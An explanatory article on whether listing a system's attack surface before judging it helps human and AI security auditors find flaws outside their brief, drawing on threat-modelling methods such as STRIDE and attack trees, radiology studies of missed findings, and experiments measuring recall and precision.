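# Does Listing the Attack Surface First Help AI Security Audits See Past Their Framing?

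## What does it mean for a security audit to be bound by its framing?

A security audit is an examination of a computer system, usually by someone other than its builders, to find vulnerabilities before an attacker does. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to cause harm. Security specialists distinguish vulnerabilities from threats. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, defines a threat as a circumstance, event or action that could do harm, and a vulnerability as the weakness that an attack exploits to bring it about. For example, if a missing permission check lets a stranger read private files, the stranger reading the files is the threat and the missing check is the vulnerability.

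Vulnerabilities matter most where an attacker can reach them, and those places together make up the attack surface. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the one between a user's programs and the core of the operating system. Data that crosses a trust boundary may need checking before anything acts on it.

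People have done most security auditing, with help from scanning programs that apply fixed rules. A lecture at the University of Maryland (2020) divides a person's search into gathering information, understanding the program, working out the attack surface, exploring, recognising a vulnerability and reporting it. An AI auditor is a language model, with or without tools, asked to do the same job. One workflow in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) gives a finished C program to an agent with no memory of how the program was written. The agent's instructions list memory-safety violations, resource-management errors, unchecked inputs and return values, and "other exploitable vulnerabilities".

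AI and human auditors have had different blind spots. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) studied AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It found the agents reliable on well-known patterns such as missing access controls, but weak on flaws specific to one contract's design, where human auditors bring context and a sense of how attackers think. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a comparison that includes the security company Snyk's own scanner, concludes that what an AI engine misses also depends heavily on its harness, the software that surrounds the model and runs it.

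An auditor starts from a brief that gives the task, the scope and whatever the client says about the code. The audit's frame is what the brief and the auditor's habits lead the auditor to examine, look for and expect. The term was used earlier in psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to choose between programmes to combat a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain. Only 22% chose the same programme when the options were described in terms of deaths and it meant that 400 people would die. They held that a frame depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms, habits and character.

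Both parts, the brief and the auditor's habits, show up in security work. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 participants reviewed a code change that contained two vulnerabilities: an error message that gave away sensitive information and a weak encryption algorithm. Participants told to focus on security were at least eight times more likely to detect vulnerabilities than those without such instructions. Language models are also sensitive to the brief, and *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) measured how far rewording the task shifts their verdicts. To study habits, Daniel Votipka interviewed 25 software testers and hackers. According to a conference summary of his talk, Swiss Cyber Storm's *Daniel Votipka*, the two groups followed similar processes but got different results, mostly because their experience differed in breadth.

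### Three ways to miss a flaw

For example, suppose a recruitment site lets applicants upload their CVs. An upload page accepts the file, a background program opens it to make a preview image, a file store keeps it, and recruiters get it from a download page. The auditor's brief is to make sure that the upload page rejects malicious files.

That request is reasonable but covers a fraction of what can go wrong. The *File Upload Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, lists threats to such a service, including flaws in the program that parses the files, files that overwrite existing ones, files big enough to fill the storage, and disclosure of other people's files. The auditor could miss a real flaw in three ways.

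- **Code the auditor never examined.** The preview program relies on an old library with a flaw in how it reads documents. It lives in a different folder from the upload page, and the auditor never opens it.
- **A type of flaw the auditor never considered.** The auditor reads the whole download page, looking for any way a harmful file could reach a recruiter. The page does not check whether the person asking for a file has a right to it, so one applicant can read another's CV. The auditor has files in mind, and the question of permission never comes up.
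- **Code the auditor examined and wrongly judged safe.** The auditor wonders whether someone could fill the store with enormous files, finds a size limit, and moves on. But the limit applies to the file as it arrives, and a compressed file can be far larger once the preview program unpacks it. (OWASP advises setting the limit with the unpacked size in mind.)

Radiology has the closest published parallel, because eye trackers can record where a clinician looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes work by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody on clinicians who searched chest x-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the clinician looked at it only briefly, and in the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for longer or returned to it but still did not report it.

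The first and last of those figures correspond fairly well to unexamined code and misjudged code. The 25% does not correspond to an unconsidered type of flaw, since all those clinicians knew that nodules were the target. Studies that plant something else in the image provide better evidence of that. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in chest scans, and 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass in the last one. In another, 20 of 24 radiologists missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. The review cautions that many of these studies cannot show that misdirected attention caused the miss. For instance, the scan with the breast mass also contained swollen lymph nodes, and noticing one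 abnormality can change how a reader searches for the next.

A log of the files an AI auditor opened can stand in for the eye tracker. *ChainVul* (2026), a benchmark built around the chain of code that leads to each vulnerability, measured how much of the relevant code its agents recovered. They recovered more than 85% both for the flaws they caught and for those they missed, which suggests that unexamined code explains few of the misses. However, the prompt had told the agents where all the available code was, and an auditor facing a large unfamiliar codebase gets no such help. A coverage figure also can't show whether an agent never thought of a flaw or thought of it and dismissed it.

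### The proposal

Threat modelling means describing a system and working out systematically what could go wrong with its security. In W3C's guide, the modeller first draws the system, preferably with a short identifier for every component and a dictionary of the parts. The modeller then looks for threats, for example by checking each component against a list of them or by following the data from one component to the next. In an enumeration-first review, which borrows this order, the auditor lists what needs examining before judging any of it. The list may include entry points, components, types of threat (commonly the six in Microsoft's STRIDE) or all of these. The proposal is that an auditor who works this way will find flaws they would have missed by following the brief alone.

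There is no reason to expect listing the attack surface first to help equally with every kind of miss. It is most likely to help with code that would otherwise go unexamined. If the auditor of the recruitment site had first written down each component, the preview program would have had its own line. But the auditor writes the list, and someone who already thinks of the service as "the upload page" may leave the preview program off. Wu and Wolfe also note that experts learn to look at less of an image, and cite a study in which radiologists searched 26% of the lung tissue on average and still took in 75% of the nodules. An auditor who gives every listed item equal attention loses some of the benefit of that skill.

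Naming a type of flaw should help an auditor who would not otherwise consider it, and some medical evidence supports this. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists missed the lesions in 21 patients on a routine read, whereas two radiologists whose instructions named that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. But in the laboratory searches of *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, observers missed 20–40% of plainly visible items even though they knew what they were looking for. Microsoft says that STRIDE, its popular list of threat categories, helps novices who have not met all the categories but may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

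A list helps least with code that the auditor has read but misjudged. The auditor who accepted the size limit had already thought of storage and read the right lines. A second look might help more. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists benefited when a system pointed them back to spots where their eyes had lingered but they had marked nothing. A list could conceivably have a similar effect if the auditor had to write down why the code is safe for each entry. It could also do harm by spreading the same effort over more entries.

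### Counting what an auditor finds

To tell whether a list has worked, one needs to count false alarms as well as discoveries. Suppose the recruitment site consists of 100 functions. Ten contain one vulnerability each and 90 are sound. Of the ten vulnerabilities, six concern malicious files, as the brief does, and four have nothing to do with them. (All the counts are invented.)

An auditor working from the brief flags eight functions, and six of those really are vulnerable. Three measures describe the result:

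- Recall is the share of the real flaws that the auditor finds: 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of the reports that are real: 6 out of 8, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of sound code that the auditor wrongly reports: 2 out of 90, or about 2%.

The table sets this auditor beside three others.

| Auditor | Functions flagged | Real flaws in the brief's area (of 6) | Real flaws elsewhere (of 4) | False alarms (of 90) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
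| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works from the brief | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 2% |
| Flags more readily | 36 | 6 | 3 | 27 | 90% | 25% | 30% |
| Discerns more | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 90% | 82% | 2% |
| Looks elsewhere | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 60% | 75% | 2% |

The auditor who flags more readily may understand the code no better than the one who works from the brief. Both could be equally suspicious of each function and differ only in how much suspicion they need before reporting it. Lowering that threshold catches more real flaws but also produces many false alarms. Even random guessing raises recall. If someone added 28 randomly chosen functions to the first auditor's eight reports, they would catch 1.2 of the four remaining flaws on average. Flagging all 100 functions would give perfect recall but only 10% precision, and the report would be useless to the client.

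Some systems lower the threshold for reporting on purpose. *AEGIS* (2026) divides a review among several language-model agents and instructs the first to report any line with even a 10% chance of belonging to a vulnerability, without worrying about false alarms. Later agents verify these reports. This is sensible, but the first agent's recall alone would be weak evidence of how well it distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code.

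### What would count as escaping the frame

An audit escapes its framing when it finds real flaws outside the brief's emphasis, at equal effort, without a matching rise in false alarms. The auditor in the table who discerns more meets that test, provided the work took no longer. The auditor who flags more readily finds the same nine flaws but does not meet it. A fair comparison would have the auditor who works from the brief flag more until both had the same false positive rate, then count the real flaws each finds outside the brief's area.

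An auditor might find three more flaws outside the area named in the brief but miss three inside it that it would otherwise have found. That auditor has exchanged one frame for another. Listing the attack surface first could easily cause this, so a study needs to report how many flaws were found inside the area and how many outside it.

Equal effort matters because an auditor with a list usually spends longer, and might have found more with the extra time alone. But effort is hard to equate because spending more does not reliably increase coverage. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, one model cost 35 times as much as another in the same harness and matched 11 fewer vulnerabilities.

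The same comparison shows two weaknesses in how researchers compute recall and precision. First, one AI configuration located 80 vulnerabilities when naming the right file was enough, but 34 when it had to point within two lines of the flaw. Second, the AI configurations reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that were missing from the reference set, the benchmark's list of known flaws. Scoring against that list alone would count those seven as false alarms. Whoever compiled the list also had a frame, so the list may omit the flaws an auditor finds outside the brief.

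An auditor can also look beyond the brief's emphasis without exceeding its authority. The emphasis directs the auditor's attention, while the authorised scope sets which systems the auditor may test. Similarly, the radiology profession typically expects radiologists to report a lung nodule they notice in an image they were asked to check for pneumonia. Microsoft advises teams to limit a threat model primarily to the system they are developing or directly connect to, and W3C has a category for external threats, which are worth recording even though dealing with them is outside the current work. If the recruitment site sends each CV to another company's virus scanner, the auditor can list the scanner, ask what the site does when it gives a wrong answer, and read the site's own code to find out, but probing the other company's servers would need that company's permission.

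## How does threat modelling list an attack surface?

An auditor could use any of several published methods to get the recruitment site's preview program onto a list. With STRIDE, as Microsoft uses it, the auditor works through a diagram of the software. With an attack tree, the auditor works back from something the attacker wants. Misuse cases start with the system's intended uses and describe how someone might abuse them, and attack surface measurement counts the routes data can take in and out. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack traces the company's written methods to a 1999 internal document and doubts that there is one correct way to model threats.

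### The data flow diagram

A data flow diagram shows where a system's data comes from, what handles it and where it is stored. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and two Microsoft colleagues, builds the diagram from four kinds of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that exchange data with the software. Processes are running code, data stores hold files or databases, and data flows are the arrows between the other elements. The modeller then adds dotted lines for the trust boundaries, which Hernan and colleagues call perhaps the most subjective part.

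The recruitment site has two external entities (the applicant and the recruiter), three processes (the upload page, the preview program and the download page) and one data store for the files. Eight data flows connect them. The applicant sends a CV to the upload page and gets a confirmation back. The upload page writes the file to the store, and the preview program reads it and writes back an image. The recruiter sends a request to the download page, which reads the file from the store and sends it to the recruiter. This is a small diagram, since Shostack puts the typical range at 10 to 150 elements.

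Hernan and colleagues give some rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it, and data must always pass through a process on the way. In their example, a system collects accounting files from a sales force and puts the results in a database. Nobody reads the database in the first diagram, because the customer never mentioned reading it. They write that this part is very much in scope for security, even if a designer might call it out of scope. A fairly mechanical rule can therefore recover something the customer left out.

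### STRIDE for each element

STRIDE lists six kinds of threat to check for in the diagram. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines spoofing as pretending to be someone or something else, and tampering as changing data without authorisation. Repudiation means denying responsibility for an action. Information disclosure means seeing data without permission, denial of service means overwhelming the system, and elevation of privilege means having permissions one shouldn't.

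Microsoft's teams did not have a good way of using these categories at first. According to Microsoft's 2007 blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*, they would hold a big meeting, look at each piece of the diagram and ask what the spoofing threat was, then the tampering threat, and so on. Eventually they noticed that some types of threat make sense only for some types of element. For instance, elevation of privilege does not apply to a data store, because it just holds data and runs with no privileges of its own. This led to a chart that lists the threats that apply to each type of element, and Microsoft calls the procedure STRIDE per element.

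Under the chart that Hernan and colleagues published, the recruitment site gives the analyst 49 cells to consider:

| Type of element | Number on the site | Threat types to consider | Cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External entity | 2 | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Process | 3 | All six | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Data store | 1 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 1 × 3 = 3 |
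| Data flow | 8 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| Total | 14 | | 49 |

The number of cells depends on the version of the chart. The 2007 post adds repudiation to data stores, partly because an attacker may flood a log with entries to hide an action, which brings the total to 50. Microsoft's current training material, *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, tells the analyst to consider all six threat types for every component and data flow, which makes 84 cells for 14 elements.

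The chart would have helped the auditor of the recruitment site in two places. It has six cells for the preview program, which the auditor never opened, and one of them covers whether a malicious document could give its sender the program's privileges. For the download page, the information disclosure cell covers whether people can read CVs they have no right to see.

It would have helped less with the size limit, since an auditor who trusts the limit will fill in the cell for denial of service and move on. Most of the work is in making such judgements. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for one tiny diagram and says that many or most of them aren't meaningful, so the analyst has to work out which ones are.

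### A store missing from the diagram

Suppose the site also has a backup store. The upload page sends it a copy of every CV, and the download page fetches that copy when the main file is damaged. Whoever drew the diagram forgot to include the backup store.

The backup store would have had three cells and its two data flows three each, so nine cells never appear. The analyst can fill in the other 49 and believe the review is complete, although it has covered only 84% of the 58 cells. (The gap is 10 cells if repudiation is added to data stores, and 18 if all six threat types are applied to every element.) The method doesn't reveal that these cells are missing, and neither do the rules of thumb. In the sales example, the database was on the diagram and visibly lacked a reader, but here the store and both its arrows are absent, and the rest of the diagram looks sensible.

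The omission can affect other work. A column in MSDN Magazine's *Security Briefs* proposes using the threat model to decide which code to review and fuzz first (fuzzing means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks). A team that followed this advice would have no reason to review or fuzz the backup code early.

Comparing the diagram with the code should catch the problem, and Shostack includes that comparison among Microsoft's checks. But people mostly had to do it by hand. He says it is an open research problem to tell automatically whether a model contains all the entry points and trust boundaries in the code.

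### STRIDE for each interaction

Threats often arise from what passes between two elements, so a second version of STRIDE has the analyst examine each interaction. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, describe an interaction as an origin, a destination and whatever passes between them. In their example, a sensor in a house sends information to a gateway that keeps no log. The gateway could later deny having received it, so the analyst should consider repudiation. As with STRIDE per element, a table shows which types of threat to consider, but this table is larger, and according to the method's documentation, the method is too complex to use without a reference chart.

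This version ties each threat to a concrete exchange, which probably makes it easier to picture. But it follows the arrows in the diagram, and people tend to draw the arrows they intend. On the recruitment site, an arrow runs from the recruiter to the download page, but none runs there from the applicant, because applicants have no business there. An applicant asking for someone else's CV is therefore not among the interactions to check, though the analyst may still think of it when considering who could pose as a recruiter. Hernan and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker needn't use the designer's tools or follow the designer's protocols.

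### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of achieving it underneath, each of which becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. To open a safe, for example, a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or install it badly beforehand. Any one of these is enough, so they are branches of an OR node. To overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it, so these are branches of an AND node.

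The analyst can then attach costs to the lowest branches and work upwards:

- The cost of an OR node is the cost of its cheapest branch.
- The cost of an AND node is the sum of the costs of its branches.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If that person's employer raised their pay enough to push the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would cost $60,000, which Schneier presumes is the price of hiring thugs to threaten them.

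If Schneier had not thought of bribery, his tree would have put the cheapest attack on the safe at $60,000 instead of $20,000. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, so leaving out a branch can make the safe look more secure than it is, but never less secure.

Trees can still shift attention away from where it started. Schneier also made one for reading a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. He writes that people generally worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, but the tree contained much easier attacks, such as recording what the victim types. He was surprised how often the parts people think are vulnerable turn out not to be.

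Analysts can't use a threat tree to question the goal it starts from. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, found that every method based on threat trees begins with a feared event.

Schneier therefore treats forging someone's signature as a separate goal with its own tree. On the recruitment site, an auditor who took the goal from the brief would draw a tree for getting a malicious file to a recruiter. Even a thorough version of that tree would not include one applicant reading another's CV.

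### Misuse cases

A use case describes how someone uses a system to get something done. Sindre and Opdahl extended the idea in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* because use cases worked well for describing a system's functions but less well for requirements such as security. *Misuse Cases* (Alexander, 2003) defines a misuse case as a use case from the point of view of someone hostile to the system.

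The analyst goes back and forth between the two sides, which Alexander compares to chess. For example, a driver wants to drive a car and a thief wants to steal it, so the driver must be able to lock the car. The thief may respond by breaking the door lock and shorting the ignition, which calls for another measure, such as locking the transmission.

Course slides from RIT, an American university, tell students to build the use cases first, then introduce the major misuse cases, then look for relationships between them. That order would work well for the download page, because "a recruiter downloads a CV" readily suggests "a stranger downloads a CV", which points to the missing permission check. It would probably work less well for the preview program and the backup store. Nobody visits the site to have a file converted or copied, so these functions may get no use case and therefore no misuse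 case.

### Measuring the attack surface

To compare the exposure of different versions of Windows, Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 "attack vectors", or features that offer likely opportunities for attack, such as enabled guest accounts and open sockets (points where a program listens for network connections). *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, gives every instance of a feature a weight and adds up the weights. An open socket counts for 1.0. A service (a program that runs in the background) counts for 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 scored 598.3 in its default configuration and 395.4 after the researchers applied a security checklist.

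Howard knew Windows security very well, but his list still left out features that help an attack without being its target, such as scripting engines. Pincus and Wing noticed this and added three vectors, bringing the list to 20. Howard, Pincus and Wing then named several things the list still missed, including programs that may start automatically because of a file's extension.

When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on Linux, they found no systematic way to identify the attack vectors (*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, 2011). They instead took features that appeared in published vulnerability bulletins and grouped them into 14 categories. A list made this way reflects the interests of whoever found the earlier vulnerabilities.

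Their replacement starts from the code. A method, in the programmer's sense of a named piece of code, is a direct entry point if it receives data from outside the system. This can happen because a user or another system calls it, because it reads stored data, or because it calls another system and gets an answer. A method that receives such data from another entry point is an indirect entry point, and the definition repeats for as long as the data keeps moving. Exit points are the same in reverse. The attack surface then has three parts:

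- the entry and exit points;
- the channels, such as sockets, through which an attacker can connect;
- the untrusted data items, which are stored data that both the system and its users can reach.

This definition would put the preview program on the list because it reads files applicants supplied, even though no applicant contacts it. It should also reveal the forgotten backup store, since the code that sends copies there is an exit point.

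Manadhata and Wing weigh each item by comparing the damage an attacker could do with it to the effort of gaining access to it. They also prove that if two systems are otherwise equal, more attacks are possible on the one with the larger attack surface. That system does not necessarily contain more vulnerabilities, because the measurement covers opportunities for attack and not the quality of the code.

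OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* describes a less formal version. The analyst spends a few hours reading the design documents from an attacker's perspective, then reads the source code and notes the entry and exit points, including forms, cookies, files, databases and messages. There may be thousands of them, so to keep the job feasible OWASP advises sorting them into types such as login pages, administrative interfaces and search functions. However, an unusual entry point can easily be overlooked in a group of ordinary ones.

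### What the analyst decides beforehand

All of these methods require a boundary around the system. Manadhata and Wing define a system's attack surface relative to its environment, so a team that treats the preview program as somebody else's product won't count its internal code. At Microsoft, the boundary often followed the organisation chart. Shostack explains that small teams modelled the features they were working on, and that company policy required threat models of "all new features and the product as a whole". As a result, teams drew many systems from the bottom up. He gives this as an example of how particular wording can have unexpected consequences. The policy acted as a brief for threat modelling and shaped what people drew.

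Microsoft's chart of threat types grew out of an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities. Shostack says that it focuses on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and he does not claim that it suits everyone. For example, the chart has no cell for an outsider who discloses information they legitimately received, which would be a privacy problem.

Specific attacks can also be easy to miss when using broad categories. Hernan and colleagues had already discussed tampering with the sales data when they consulted a more detailed set of questions from a Microsoft book. One question concerned replay, where someone sends a valid message a second time. Nobody had thought of this attack when using the six categories, and a salesperson could have used it to count the same sales twice and win a trip to Hawaii.

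How closely an analyst examines each item depends on what they assume they can trust. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes eSTRIDE, a variant that saves time by skipping threats to elements the analyst assumes are already protected. If the assumption is wrong, the method skips a real threat. Shostack adds that data which has passed one check is trustworthy only for certain purposes. The recruitment site's size limit, for example, checks only the compressed file. Microsoft currently advises teams to challenge such assumptions, for example the belief that all logged-in users mean well.

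Finally, the analyst has to decide when to stop. Hernan and colleagues repeat the process until they are comfortable with the remaining threats. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack thinks a team is doing pretty well once its diagrams show all the relevant parts and it has taken every element through STRIDE. He compares this to checking that all the doors and windows have locks, and says that going further depends on risk, budget and experience. Neither rule would have required the recruitment team to keep looking for a backup store.

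### Revision and review

Practitioners know that first drafts are incomplete, so they advise against treating a threat model as finished after one sitting. Hernan and colleagues redrew their own diagram before analysing it. Schneier advises asking someone else to add to an attack tree, and repeating this over several months if necessary. In its current training material, Microsoft advises updating the model when features or integrations are added, and having both developers and security staff review it. In its guidance on design reviews, Microsoft also recommends inviting testers and product owners.

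Shostack also suggests looking at where the threats fall in the system. If they are all in one place, the team may be considering only the most obvious way in. This is a useful check on framing because the team doesn't need to know what is missing, though it can only prompt them to search for it.

I think this reply is largely right about the backup store. 

Someone who runs the site's servers would probably spot the omission at once, just as Pincus and Wing spotted what Howard had left out. The benefit depends on reviewers knowing different things and asking what is missing as well as checking what is there. Reviewers who all start from the same diagram may spend their time improving its 49 answers.

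It is harder to say how well any of this works in practice. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case STRIDE revealed a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later, but they don't compare those teams with similar teams that didn't use it. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he replied that he claimed only that they were useful.

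## Do people find more threats when they use these methods?

When university researchers began testing STRIDE, Microsoft had published no figures on how well it works. Most experiments since then compare one method with another. Very few compare people who use a method with people who use none, and hardly any check whether a list of threats helps people find vulnerabilities in running code. An auditor deciding whether to list the attack surface first would mostly want these last two kinds of evidence.

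### What people miss with STRIDE

The first measurements come from Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*. They observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science using STRIDE per element, with no comparison group. The students analysed a news publisher's system for producing digital editions and delivering them to subscribers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. Each team had about 50 pages of documentation and a catalogue of 12 "threat trees", which break the types of threat down into more specific attacks.

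On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 81%, but average recall was 36%. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, excluding the time spent writing threats up.

Results varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Eight of the ten teams had a recall below 40%. The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it reported.

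The researchers judged all ten diagrams to be correct, so bad diagrams don't explain the misses. The students also had a chart of the threat types to consider and a catalogue of attacks to go through, but most teams still missed most of the threats. The researchers checked whether teams kept forgetting the same threats under information disclosure and denial of service, and found no such pattern. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. The catalogue has 20 entries for denial of service, and teams missed almost three times as many threats of that type as they found.

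This is discouraging for enumeration-first review, because listing an item doesn't ensure that anyone will think about it properly. The students also didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Scandariato and colleagues recommend that training stress overlooked threats to prevent over-confidence.

In the third year, 16 more students in four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and the students spent about three times as long on the task. Precision was 76% and recall 31%. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to think the low recall of the first two years was due to chance.

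### Which threats counted as true

Recall depends on what the researchers counted as a real threat. Two security experts first decided which entries in the catalogue applied to the publishing system. For example, the students had to assume that the communication links were unencrypted, so weaknesses in encryption protocols did not apply. A reported threat was correct if it matched an entry in the catalogue, fitted the assumptions and was realistic. The experts counted an applicable entry as missed if the team gave no example of it.

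The students therefore found 36% of the threats in a catalogue they had in front of them. A realistic threat missing from the catalogue would have counted as a mistake. The study shows how thoroughly people work through a list, but it can't show whether the list helps them notice threats it leaves out.

The experts also made a longer list by applying the catalogue to every element separately, which gave an average of 214 threats per diagram. They didn't use this list to calculate recall because the teams, with their instructors' approval, had given one example of a recurring threat instead of repeating it for each element. Against 214 threats, the same 21 correct answers would give a recall of about 10%.

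### One method against another

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested the two versions of STRIDE on 110 first-year master's students. In a four-hour session, 14 teams used STRIDE per element and 13 used STRIDE per interaction to analyse a system that monitors homes through sensors and sends alerts to their owners.

The teams that went element by element found 14.3 correct threats on average and missed 8.8. The teams that went interaction by interaction found 11.6 and missed 11.8. Average recall was 62% for the element teams and 49% for the interaction teams, a statistically significant difference. Precision was about 60% for both.

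Much of the gap in correct threats came from tampering and denial of service. The two versions' charts may partly explain this. Tampering is 3 of the 20 entries in the chart for elements (15%), but 3 of the 72 in the chart for interactions (4%). If the charts are responsible, people found more of the threats that appeared more often in their chart, which means the method itself framed their search. The charts can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in recall was similar when the researchers left out denial of service. The researchers also suggest that the documentation for interactions is harder to use.

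A chart can also encourage people to pad their answers. About 30% of the threats that teams reported were duplicates. Tuma and Scandariato attribute most of these to teams inventing threats to fill every cell in the chart or misusing the shortcut for treating similar elements together. The researchers discarded duplicates before calculating precision, so the reports would have been less useful to a reader than a precision of 60% suggests.

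Tuma and Scandariato made a separate list of true threats for each team, because each team had drawn its own diagram. This is fairer than marking everyone against a diagram they didn't use. However, such a list is unlikely to include threats to a component that the team forgot. If the recruitment site's auditors had left out the backup store, this way of marking might not have lowered their recall.

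Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment with 45 master's students, nearly all working in pairs, who had about two hours. They merged the earlier lists of true threats into one. This time the interaction teams did slightly better, averaging 5.9 correct threats against 5.3, with a precision of 43% against 40%. The differences in precision and in correct threats per hour were not statistically significant. But the experiment was also too noisy to show that the methods were equivalent, which Mbaka and Tuma defined as being within five percentage points on precision and within half a correct threat per hour. They didn't count missed threats, so the original difference in recall remains unreplicated.

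Mbaka and Tuma describe a similar case with a different pair of methods. In one experiment, people found more threats with a visual method of risk assessment than with a textual one, but in a replication the two methods came out equivalent. A single student experiment is therefore weak evidence for preferring one method.

According to Scandariato and colleagues, Opdahl and Sindre found in an experiment with 63 students that attack trees might lead people to identify more threats than misuse cases do. But Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant, so a student who wrote down every idea, good or bad, would have scored well.

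Carnegie Mellon University's *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (2018) describes how the university's Software Engineering Institute compared STRIDE with two methods that rely more on imagination. Security Cards are physical cards that prompt a group to brainstorm about topics such as an attacker's motives and abilities. In Persona non Grata, the analyst invents characters who would misuse the system and works out what they would do.

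Each method had a different weakness. STRIDE teams reported few false threats, but their results were inconsistent and seemed to depend on the team's members and their experience. Security Cards teams found almost all the types of threat but also reported many false threats. Persona non Grata teams reported few false threats and got consistent results, but they tended to find only some of the types.

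This result could mean that the cards helped people think of more kinds of attack, or just that they made people more willing to write down doubtful ideas. The consistency of Persona non Grata also has a drawback. If every team finds the same subset of threats, they all miss the rest, so adding a second team that uses the same method won't help much.

### Professionals and a shorter list

Most of these results come from students. Researchers often defend this choice by citing studies in which students performed about as well as professionals on certain tasks, but few experiments on threat modelling have compared the two groups.

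Tuma and colleagues studied practitioners at two automotive companies. At each company, one team used STRIDE and another used the quicker eSTRIDE. In eSTRIDE, a team first ranks what needs protecting, then follows only the high-priority items through the diagram. At a truck manufacturer, seven people, most of them with security training, analysed an app for updating truck software. At a smaller company that develops autonomous driving technology, six security novices analysed a system for testing components.

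| Company | Method | Correct threats | High-priority threats among them | Incorrect threats | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck manufacturer | STRIDE | 12 | 4 | 15 | 3 h 50 min |
| Truck manufacturer | eSTRIDE | 13 | 8 | 0 | 5 h 10 min |
| Autonomous driving company | STRIDE | 40 | 6 | 12 | 7 h |
| Autonomous driving company | eSTRIDE | 32 | 15 | 14 | 5 h 45 min |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, even though their method involves examining less. This suggests that an exhaustive list may not be the best use of limited time. But each company had only one team per method, so the result could easily reflect who was on the teams. Some of the researchers had designed eSTRIDE, and they assigned the priorities, although they checked the less clear cases with the companies.

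The two teams at each company also found surprisingly different threats. At the truck manufacturer, the teams found 19 correct threats between them, and only six appeared in both reports. At the other company, they found 58, with 14 in both reports. Tuma and colleagues did not list the true threats in advance or measure recall, but these totals set an upper limit on it. No team found more than 69% of the correct threats that the two teams at its company found together, and both teams may have missed others.

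Some of the misses at the truck manufacturer were errors of judgement. In their first account of that study, Tuma and colleagues describe threats, most of them high-priority, that the eSTRIDE team found and the STRIDE team missed. The STRIDE team had considered the right type of threat but dismissed it when they could not find a way to attack, writing in one case, "Repudiation is not a problem." A longer list would not have helped, because the team had already thought of that type of threat.

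The two accounts of the truck study also show how much precision depends on how researchers mark the threats. The STRIDE team reported 27 threats, but 15 of them gave too little information for the researchers to judge. One entry read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The first account put these 15 in a separate category and reported 100% precision for the team. The later account counted them as incorrect, which lowered the team's precision to 44%.

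Expertise made some difference to the types of threat people found. The novices reported no elevation of privilege threats and concentrated on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The truck manufacturer's teams spread their findings more evenly over the six types. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) describes the same contrast between experts and non-experts in earlier work.

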